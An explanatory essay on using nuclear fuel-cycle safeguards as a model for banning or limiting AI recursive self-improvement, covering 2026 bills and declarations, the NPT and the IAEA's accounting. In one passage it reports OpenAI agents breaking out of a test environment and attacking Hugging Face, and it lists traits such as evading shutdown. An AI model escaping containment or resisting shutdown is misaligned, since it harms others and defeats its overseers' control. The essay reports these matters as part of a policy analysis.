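# Nuclear fuel-cycle safeguards as a model for banning AI self-improvement

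## What would a ban on AI self-improvement forbid, and why compare it with uranium?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, uses nuclear safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection) to check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Its inspectors concentrate on the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to making reactor fuel and handling it after use, because two of those steps can also produce the explosive material for a bomb. In 2026 scientists, campaigners and members of the US Congress asked for controls at a comparable point in artificial intelligence. They want governments to restrict AI systems that work on improving AI, because they fear such systems could lead, perhaps quickly, to machines that people cannot control.

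A ban on AI self-improvement would forbid or limit one way of building AI and leave most uses of AI alone. Uranium is a natural comparison because governments have more than half a century of experience policing a production step that has peaceful uses but can also lead to nuclear weapons.

### Why the material is the hard part of a bomb

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can break apart, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough of the material is packed closely enough together (a critical mass), this chain reaction grows until the device blows itself apart. Very few substances can do this, and nearly all nuclear weapons rely on uranium-235, plutonium-239 or both.

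Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers separate them by exploiting a difference in weight of little more than one per cent. Today they usually use gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders filled with a uranium gas. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge adds so little, plants connect hundreds or thousands of them and pass the gas from one to the next. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent, and the same type of machine can produce either.

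Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but any reactor that contains uranium-238 makes some, because uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and then decays into plutonium-239. The plutonium stays inside the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. The chemistry is more conventional than the technology used for enrichment, but workers have to do it remotely from behind thick shielding.

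Designing a crude bomb is a modest obstacle compared with either process. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without fully testing the design, because its makers trusted a mechanism that fired one piece of uranium into another. (Plutonium needs a more difficult design, which they did test first.) More than four-fifths of the money for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built those bombs, went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium. About 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons. Making a warhead small enough for a missile is a further engineering problem, but a state cannot build any bomb without the material.

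The main legal instrument is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material, and in return they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to inspect it, and it still does both.

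### How AI could come to build AI

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers train the model by running data through it on specialised chips, which adjust the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Compute means both the chips and the arithmetic they perform, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten million billion billion. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Unlike enriched uranium, the file can be copied at almost no cost.

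AI developers run many smaller experiments before a big training run. A researcher proposes a change to the data, the model's structure or the training procedure, writes the code, trains a small version, reads the results and decides what to try next. Until recently people did nearly all of this. AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a code editor and work through many steps towards a goal, now do a growing part of it. According to Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, AI now writes 80 per cent of the code at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Automated AI research means AI systems designing, running and interpreting the experiments that improve AI.

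Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a possible loop in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same faster and with less and less human work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes into it. Agents might improve the algorithms behind AI, and so become better at improving algorithms. Or the training procedure might stay fixed while the model learns to learn, for example by writing its own training data, training on it and then writing better data. The paper calls both routes speculative and says it is highly uncertain whether either would produce rapid gains.

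Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, is distinct from self-improvement. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) describes self-improvement as a method and superintelligence as a level of capability. A company might reach superintelligence with people directing every step of the research, which a ban on self-improvement would not cover. The ban might also stop a self-improving system that would have stalled at a harmless level.

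### Regulating the step before the danger

The case for controlling the earlier step is much the same in both fields. A finished bomb is small enough to hide, and once a government has one, outsiders have few good options. The plants that make its nuclear material are larger and come first. With AI, the finished system is also hard to describe, as the successive drafts of one American bill show.

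Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A court could plausibly read that as covering products already on sale. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the unveiled bill covered systems that exceed human performance "across most domains" or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. That definition is narrower, but someone must still decide which domains count and how to measure performance in them. A regulator who waited for proof that a system could disempower humanity would also act too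 late.

A rule against self-improvement avoids these questions but raises others. Enrichment produces fuel for power stations, and automated research may have benefits too. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) mentions the hope of rapid breakthroughs in medicine and engineering. Any control at the earlier step also restricts people with good purposes, so whoever writes the rule must decide how much of the activity to allow. People who want limits disagree about how much that should be.

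### Ban, limit or pace

In 2024, an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line through the International Dialogues on AI Safety that other calls build on. It would let an AI system work on improving itself or another AI only with "explicit human approval and assistance". Read literally, this allows self-improvement if people approve it and take part, so it is a condition rather than a ban.

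Clymer and colleagues observed that nobody had settled what meaningful approval would be. A manager could sign off a month of machine-designed experiments without following them, which may not be the kind of approval the scientists intended. To address this, they held a two-day workshop where 20 participants from several countries agreed on two thresholds. A company reaches one when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. It reaches the other when agents could advance to catastrophic capabilities quickly (within a year, for example), using less than 100 times the compute of a leading training run and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

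Neither threshold would require a company to stop. Clymer and colleagues call them "communication tools, not triggers for action". They ask that a company that has crossed one should already understand how its systems are trained and tested, be able to detect agents misusing its compute, report emerging catastrophic risks to its home government and protect its software from theft.

By September 2026 the requests had become more urgent, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, a civil-society coalition published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which 22 organisations signed within days. Its central demand is "Limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". The signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want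 governments to turn those limits into a "common, independently verified threshold", with an authority able to enforce the rules and auditors who choose what to test and may publish what they find.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had already called for international red lines and for independent verification in place of self-reporting, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Four days after the coalition's statement, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, repeated Türk's appeal on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank that had also signed the statement. He wrote that countries should press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until researchers have made it safe, and meanwhile fund hardware that could verify a future agreement between China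 and the United States.

Both statements depend on the word "until", but neither specifies what evidence would lift the limit. If lifting it requires a convincing demonstration that a self-improving system will stay under control, the limit would work as a ban for as long as nobody knows how to give one.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district lies in Silicon Valley, uses the word "ban". In a television interview on 27 September, reported by the news agency IANS, he proposed a US-China treaty, "both enforceable and verifiable", that would prohibit recursively self-improving AI and monitor the leading laboratories. He described the target as "AI that can train itself" and said that nobody could yet build it. His domestic plan is more conditional. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, cites a CNBC report that Khanna was preparing a Human Control Over AI Act, with criminal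 penalties, that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Its duration would be similar to that of the coalition's limit, but a limit leaves companies free to work below some threshold, whereas a ban forbids the whole activity, however narrowly the law defines it, until someone lifts the ban.

Khanna also backs the Sanders-Casar bill, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence. According to a Hong Kong news report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), it would also prohibit any system that shows precursor traits of superintelligence, including evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and improving itself recursively. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Casar told reporters the bill bans "AI building AI". The sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation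 to Create New Federal Agency*, quotes him as saying "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The words "instead of humans" matter because a laboratory where agents write most of the code and people choose the experiments could say that its AI works with humans, not instead of them. The 2024 red line leaves room for the same defence.

The bill would also impose a pause, which in the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones. The pause would restrict much more than self-improvement, because it would stop large-scale development whether people or machines do the research.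 But it would not cover an agent that improves small models, which only the precursor clause could prohibit.

The sponsors drew a different nuclear parallel. Sanders said he modelled the penalties, which run to 20 years in prison, on the law against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* likened the status he wants for superintelligence to that of enriched uranium. In the bill's structure, however, superintelligence is closer to the bomb. The precursor clause resembles a control on enrichment, as does the requirement, described by Scripps News, that companies hold a federal charter and open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators.

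Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. The Standard reported that both were still in committee in early November. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered the proposal unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, asked her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear. If the bills have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

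The heads of the AI companies have asked for something looser than a ban. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier". Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that this means deliberately slowing how fast the best models improve. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Pacing limits speed and need not forbid any particular research method. Amodei did write that companies must pursue self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", and in November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quoted those words against him. In that post Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, told Anthropic to stop its drive for self-improvement at once and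 to support a law that would also bind its competitors. The post is a campaign document, and its account of Anthropic's conduct is one-sided. Aguirre's demand is stronger than the limit his institute had asked for seven weeks earlier.

In a June 2026 report, Anthropic argued that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein recounts that the company itself cited a nuclear precedent, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a class of missiles, and warned that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. That treaty covered finished weapons, whereas fuel-cycle safeguards start earlier, with the nuclear material, so they may offer a different answer to the concealment problem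 or run into it in another form.

Others reject all of these options. Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage the technology, not rein it in, and The Standard reports that his administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Critics of the Sanders-Casar bill fear that it would weaken American competitiveness. The premise is also disputed. Mail & Guardian reports that sceptics of predictions about recursive self-improvement point to how unreliable current models are.

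### How scholars use the nuclear comparison

Researchers were comparing AI with nuclear technology well before these proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions for lessons on governing AI. These works cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

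Many critics think the two fields are too different for such lessons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the critics misjudge the comparison's purpose. In her reading, scholars mostly use it in three ways that do not require the fields to be closely alike.

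One use of the nuclear comparison is to borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that rival powers might deter one another from a bid for superintelligence because each could sabotage the infrastructure the other would need.

Nuclear history also offers warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have transferred dangerous nuclear activities from states to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance, and they infer that rivals will find a proposal that locks in one country's AI lead just as unfair. Ord argues that if even the Manhattan Project could not keep its secrets from Soviet spies, a leading AI company should not expect to keep its rivals far behind while it does its safety work at the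 last minute.

The remaining use of the comparison with uranium is to widen the range of policies people will discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that between 1944 and 1951 senior figures seriously considered schemes for international control that would normally have seemed naive. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived one such scheme for emerging technologies.

Hatz's defence of the comparison is persuasive for these purposes, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. Her method does bias the result slightly, because she searched only for English-language works and excluded those that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. The 43 works may therefore omit some of the analogy's sharper critics. More importantly, her defence does not cover every use of the comparison. Hatz grants that transferring a policy directly from one field to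 the other would require close similarity between them. A proposal to police automated AI research as inspectors police enrichment is such a transfer, so the critics' objections apply to it in full, especially the objection that AI is hard to detect.

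## Why do nuclear rules aim at making fuel rather than at bombs, and do they ban it?

Nuclear law contains no general ban on making material that could go into a bomb. American officials proposed something close to one in 1946, but the treaty that most governments later joined lets its members enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection. Outright bans exist only in separate agreements with particular countries. Anyone who wants to copy "the nuclear model" for automated AI research therefore has to say which of these arrangements they mean.

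### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to decide what the country should propose to the new United Nations. Acheson got technical help from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, supplied much of the thinking. Their work became the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

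The consultants divided nuclear work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. They counted an activity as dangerous if, as it stood or after small changes to the plant, it solved one of a bomb-maker's three problems: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and building the weapon. By this test, uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium-producing reactors, reprocessing and research on explosives were dangerous, whatever their purpose. Medical use of radioactive tracers and small research reactors were safe. The consultants also hoped that nations could run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which contains enough of an unsuitable isotope to make it unusable in a bomb without further processing.

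Scientists questioned that hope almost at once. The State Department published the report on 28 March, and in a press notice of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), it announced that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had gathered leading project scientists to assess how much safety denaturing gave. They thought it useful but too weak to support a control system alone. Denaturing works fairly well for uranium, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the material again. Plutonium is much harder to spoil, and American weapon scientists later concluded that even plutonium from ordinary power reactors could serve in a bomb. The physics was well understood by the standards of today's AI research, yet the experts still drew part of the line between safe and dangerous material in the wrong place.

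The consultants considered a simpler scheme, in which nations would keep their own plants, promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check. They rejected it because an enrichment plant is also a potential bomb factory, and a nation's rivals would know it. Inspectors would have to tell honest from dishonest work inside identical plants. They would need to be as skilled as the engineers they were watching, and few people with those skills would want a career checking others' work. The consultants concluded that national rivalry would "make inspection unworkable as a sole means of control" (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). Acheson's committee agreed in its covering letter, saying it saw little hope in an organisation that relied on a commitment to "outlaw" atomic war (Famous Trials, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*).

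The proposed remedy was international ownership. An Atomic Development Authority would control the uranium mines and run the enrichment and reprocessing plants, leaving nations and companies as much freedom as possible in everything else. This would make inspection easier, because any national enrichment plant would be illegal and an inspector who found one would not have to prove what its owner intended. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if a government seized the ones on its territory, other countries would have plants of their own and some warning before the first bomb. The point about intent also applies to AI, because a company can use the same experiment to improve an ordinary product or to advance a self-improving system.

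President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council be able to veto them. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the control system was working. Soviet diplomats wanted to ban bombs and destroy the existing ones first, and settle the details of control later. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

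In Hatz's account, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure on Soviet suspicion of American dominance, but also on the growing tension of the Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring inside the United States. The failure is weak evidence about whether international ownership would have worked, because nobody tried it. It does show how hard it is to agree on the order of steps when one country already has the weapon and another is trying to catch up.

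### From ownership to inspection

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different bargain to the UN, which he called Atoms for Peace. Nations would control their own nuclear technology, and the United States would help them obtain it if they used it peacefully. He wanted the nuclear powers to give some of their bomb material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. That pool stayed small, but the proposal led governments to create the IAEA. Meanwhile, the United States exported research reactors and trained foreign engineers under agreements with individual countries.

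*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with four other international security arrangements to draw lessons for AI. It concludes that sharing benefits gives states a reason to join, as the IAEA's help with nuclear energy does. Some AI proposals copy this, such as O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz reviews. Participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together restrict supplies to countries that stay out. But under Eisenhower's bargain, the training and equipment that attracted members also taught them skills that a weapons programme could use.

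By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the two powers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both stood to gain from limiting their spread. They doubt that the leading AI powers will reach a similar agreement until those powers agree on what stability in AI would mean. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, and three of its articles set out the core of the bargain.

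Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans non-weapon members from acquiring nuclear weapons or seeking help in making them. The ban also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a country cannot evade it by saying its bomb is for peaceful work such as digging canals. The treaty does not define a nuclear weapon, and its negotiators left open exactly how far a state could go towards one before it had begun to "manufacture" it.

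Article III requires safeguards on all the nuclear material in a non-weapon member's peaceful activities, to verify that none of it goes into explosives. It also bars members from selling nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material involved. Safeguards must not hamper a country's economic or technological development.

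Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in line with Articles I and II. (Article I forbids the weapon states to give others nuclear weapons or help them make any.) Article IV also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology.

### What the treaty leaves legal

None of these articles forbids enrichment or reprocessing. William Foster, who led the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that enriching uranium, or stockpiling bomb-usable material for a peaceful programme, would not violate Article II as long as safeguards covered the work. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium as non-weapon states. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American non-proliferation group, opposes enrichment in Saudi Arabia but accepts that the treaty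 allows it under safeguards.

Governments disagree about how strong the permission is. Iran has long claimed that Article IV gives it a right to enrich, and American officials have answered that the treaty mentions no such right. Which reading is right affects whether other countries may press a state to stop enriching without denying it something the treaty guarantees. On either reading, a declared enrichment plant under inspection is lawful.

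The 1968 treaty therefore allows much of what the consultants of 1946 thought unworkable. A country may own a plant that can make bomb material, and outsiders rely on inspectors to learn if it misuses the plant. A member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice and keep its engineers and machines.

The treaty leaves two further gaps. The five recognised weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty does not stop them from producing more bomb material in the meantime. And because Article II concerns explosives, a non-weapon state may use nuclear material for some military purposes, such as fuelling a submarine. Its safeguards agreement lets it withdraw that material from normal inspection after making an arrangement with the IAEA. South Korea formally notified the agency in September that it wanted to discuss such an arrangement for the nuclear-powered submarines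 it plans to build, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026).

An AI rule copied closely from the NPT would ban some end product, presumably superintelligence, and allow automated AI research under inspection. Among the 2026 proposals, the closest match would be a licence with independent checks. Khanna's proposed ban on self-improving AI would be stricter than any NPT rule on enrichment.

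### Where governments went further

India exposed a gap in the original rules in 1974, when it exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. India had never joined the NPT, so it had not broken the treaty. The main exporters began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978. These asked members to restrain sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to buyers who accepted safeguards. Under American pressure, France abandoned plans to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

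The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that now has 48 members, agreed in 2011 that members should authorise enrichment and reprocessing exports only to countries with a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The protocol, a voluntary agreement dating from 1997, gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared activity. A country still working towards a protocol can qualify through another arrangement that the IAEA's board has approved, such as a regional system for accounting for nuclear material.

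The Nuclear Suppliers Group's export controls affect only what a government has to buy from other countries, and its guidelines are not binding. In 2008 the members exempted India from their general rule against nuclear trade with countries that refuse full safeguards, even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation. According to the Arms Control Association, the American government had promised that the deal would lead to reactor sales to India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since.

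In a joint declaration of 1992, North and South Korea promised not to make or possess nuclear weapons, and also not to possess enrichment or reprocessing facilities. This banned the plants themselves, as the 1946 plan would have done, but created no international owner. The ban covered the right facilities, but the two countries were supposed to inspect each other and never agreed how. North Korea already had a reprocessing plant, later enriched uranium as well, and tested a bomb in 2006. South Korea, under American pressure and protected by its American alliance, has not built enrichment or reprocessing plants.

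The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires such an agreement before major nuclear exports, which gives Washington bargaining power. People in the field call the Emirati promise the "gold standard". The Emirates gave up relatively little, because they had no enrichment industry and could buy fuel abroad. Under the agreement, they can ask to renegotiate if the United States gives better terms to another non-weapon state in the Middle East.

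In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty that would limit the weapon states by banning the production of fissile material (material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which was expected to negotiate it, works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked negotiations for years because it fears that a halt would leave India with the larger stock. By 1996, four of the five recognised weapon states had announced that they had stopped such production, but each could reverse its decision. Even this treaty would leave civilian enrichment legal.

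Bans on enrichment and reprocessing have so far worked best with countries that had not yet built the plants and wanted something from a stronger partner. There are few cases, so the pattern is only suggestive. It is still discouraging for a ban on automated AI research, which would have to bind companies and governments that already do the work and don't need anyone else's permission.

### Saudi Arabia and South Korea in 2026

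The gold standard is now under strain. Saudi Arabia has no enrichment plant, but its energy minister said in 2023 that the country planned to develop the entire fuel cycle. Negotiations with Washington stalled for more than a decade because the kingdom would not renounce enrichment and reprocessing or accept the Additional Protocol. The Trump administration dropped both conditions, and the two countries' energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership.

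The U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation deal does not immediately authorise enrichment, but it sets out how the two governments could approve it. Trump has said that the deal does not allow enrichment. Under its text, if both governments agreed in writing after a two-year joint study, Saudi Arabia could host enrichment up to 5 per cent uranium-235. The limit could rise to 20 per cent after a further study. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) describes one option, a plant that Americans would build and operate so that Saudi staff had no direct access to the technology. The Wall Street Journal has reported that if the joint study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another country after ten years.

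The NPT already allows Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium, so the agreement gives it no new right under that treaty. The agreement does remove an American obstacle, and it may lead the United States to supply enrichment equipment, which it has never done for a non-weapon state. Inspectors would also have less access than under the Additional Protocol, because the substitute agreement covers only sites where the two countries work together. It would therefore do little to uncover a secret plant elsewhere.

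The administration argues that American companies would control any enrichment and that the deal keeps Riyadh from turning to Russia or China. The Arms Control Association replies that neither country has supplied the kingdom with enrichment technology, though both already cooperate with it, and that both belong to the group whose guidelines call for the Additional Protocol. It also worries that knowledge could leak, or that the Saudis could seize the plant if relations broke down. The crown prince said in 2018 that his country would seek a bomb as soon as possible if Iran built one. Ynet's *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*, citing The Washington Post, describes a classified American assessment that the kingdom has kept open the option of acquiring nuclear weapons.

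As of early December, the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement is close to taking effect. Congress has until the middle of the month to block it, and ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reported on 4 December that a close Senate vote was imminent. The House would also have to vote against the deal, and Trump could veto the result. If the attempt fails, the two governments must still exchange diplomatic letters before the deal takes effect, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, although the text contains no such condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the deal will come into force but that the new Congress, with Democratic majorities, could make it difficult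 to carry out.

South Korea needs American consent to enrich or reprocess material covered by its nuclear agreement with the United States. It can enrich to below 20 per cent only if a joint high-level commission agrees, whereas Japan has advance consent to reprocess. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued in July that American willingness to consider Saudi enrichment had exposed an inconsistency in US policy. Washington promised in November 2025 to support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, but the two sides have held only one round of talks, in June. *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) linked the slow progress to delays in South Korean investment.

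An American official told reporters in late October that he saw opportunities to cooperate on both technologies but that "there are a lot of issues", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. The talks were still stalled in early December, according to the latest account, UA.News' *Seul oczekuje pełnego przywrócenia wymiany danych wywiadowczych z USA*, which relays the Korea Herald. The two presidents are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at the G20 summit in Miami. Any South Korean enrichment plant would also contradict the 1992 declaration, which South Korea has observed but North Korea has not.

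Both disputes show a weakness of controls that governments negotiate country by country. Each exception gives the next country a reason to ask for the same, and the supplier may care more about a contract or an alliance than about the rule. An American company that accepted limits on automated AI research would have a similar complaint if the government allowed a competitor to exceed them.

### Four models for AI

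Governments have proposed or tried four ways to control the production of bomb material, and they often combine them. The AI version of each would be quite different:

- Prohibition, as in the Korean declaration and the Emirati agreement, would forbid companies and governments to use AI systems to carry out research that improves AI, even under human supervision.
- Permission under inspection, the NPT's approach, would let them automate AI research up to an agreed limit while independent inspectors checked what the systems were doing.
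- International ownership, as in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, would give a single international laboratory the sole right to do automated AI research.
- Denial of supplies, the method of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, would have the countries that make advanced chips and chip-making machines refuse to sell them to anyone who would not accept limits on automated AI research.

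## How do inspectors check that nuclear material has not been diverted?

If governments may enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, much depends on whether inspectors would notice a diversion, meaning the removal of declared material from peaceful use. In the IAEA's original method, which resembles a financial audit, inspectors compare a plant's records with what they can count and measure on site. This method can only check the records that inspectors are given, and in 1991 Iraq turned out to have a large enrichment programme that it had never declared. Since then the agency has also looked for undeclared material and plants.

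### What a state declares

NPT members without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. In each country, a national office collects records from the plants and reports to the IAEA in Vienna.

These accounts do not cover mines. Full accounting starts when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, and stops when a plant has consumed the material or diluted it so far that nobody could practicably recover it (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022).

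The state must also notify the agency as soon as it decides to build a plant. For each plant, it must describe the layout, the routes the material will take and the points where staff will measure it. Inspectors check the building against this description and keep a list of the equipment the plant cannot run without, so that they can recognise if its purpose later changes.

Because operators worry about trade secrets, the model agreement lets a state ask for a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out without studying the process. Disputes can still arise. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that in 2004 inspectors arrived at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant and found large parts of it behind walls and coverings. The two sides agreed on terms for a visit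 later that year. AI companies, whose research methods are among their most valuable secrets, would probably ask for a similar zone.

### Balancing the books

The agency divides nuclear sites into "material balance areas", zones where staff can measure everything that crosses the boundary and take stock of what is inside. For each zone and each accounting period, usually about a year, the sum is:

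material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, according to its books. If the staff measure 560 kg, 40 kg is unaccounted for.

At a power reactor, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material should be zero, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. Any other result suggests a bookkeeping mistake or possible diversion. Plants that handle material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, almost never get zero. Plutonium sticks to the insides of pipes and glove boxes, some leaves with the waste, and every measurement has some error. The difference can even be negative, as if the plant had gained material. The IAEA expects the balance to have an uncertainty of about 0.2 per cent at an enrichment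 plant, 1 per cent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, 4 per cent at a scrap store and 25 per cent at a waste store.

Inspectors try to be present when the operator takes the physical inventory. They compare the accounts with the plant's operating records and with the reports the state sent to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They sort the stock into groups of similar items and test a sample from each group. Some tests leave the item intact, such as weighing a drum or measuring the gamma rays that pass through its wall. For others, inspectors remove a little material and send it to the agency's laboratories. They also check the operator's own instruments, partly by having plant staff measure standards the agency supplies.

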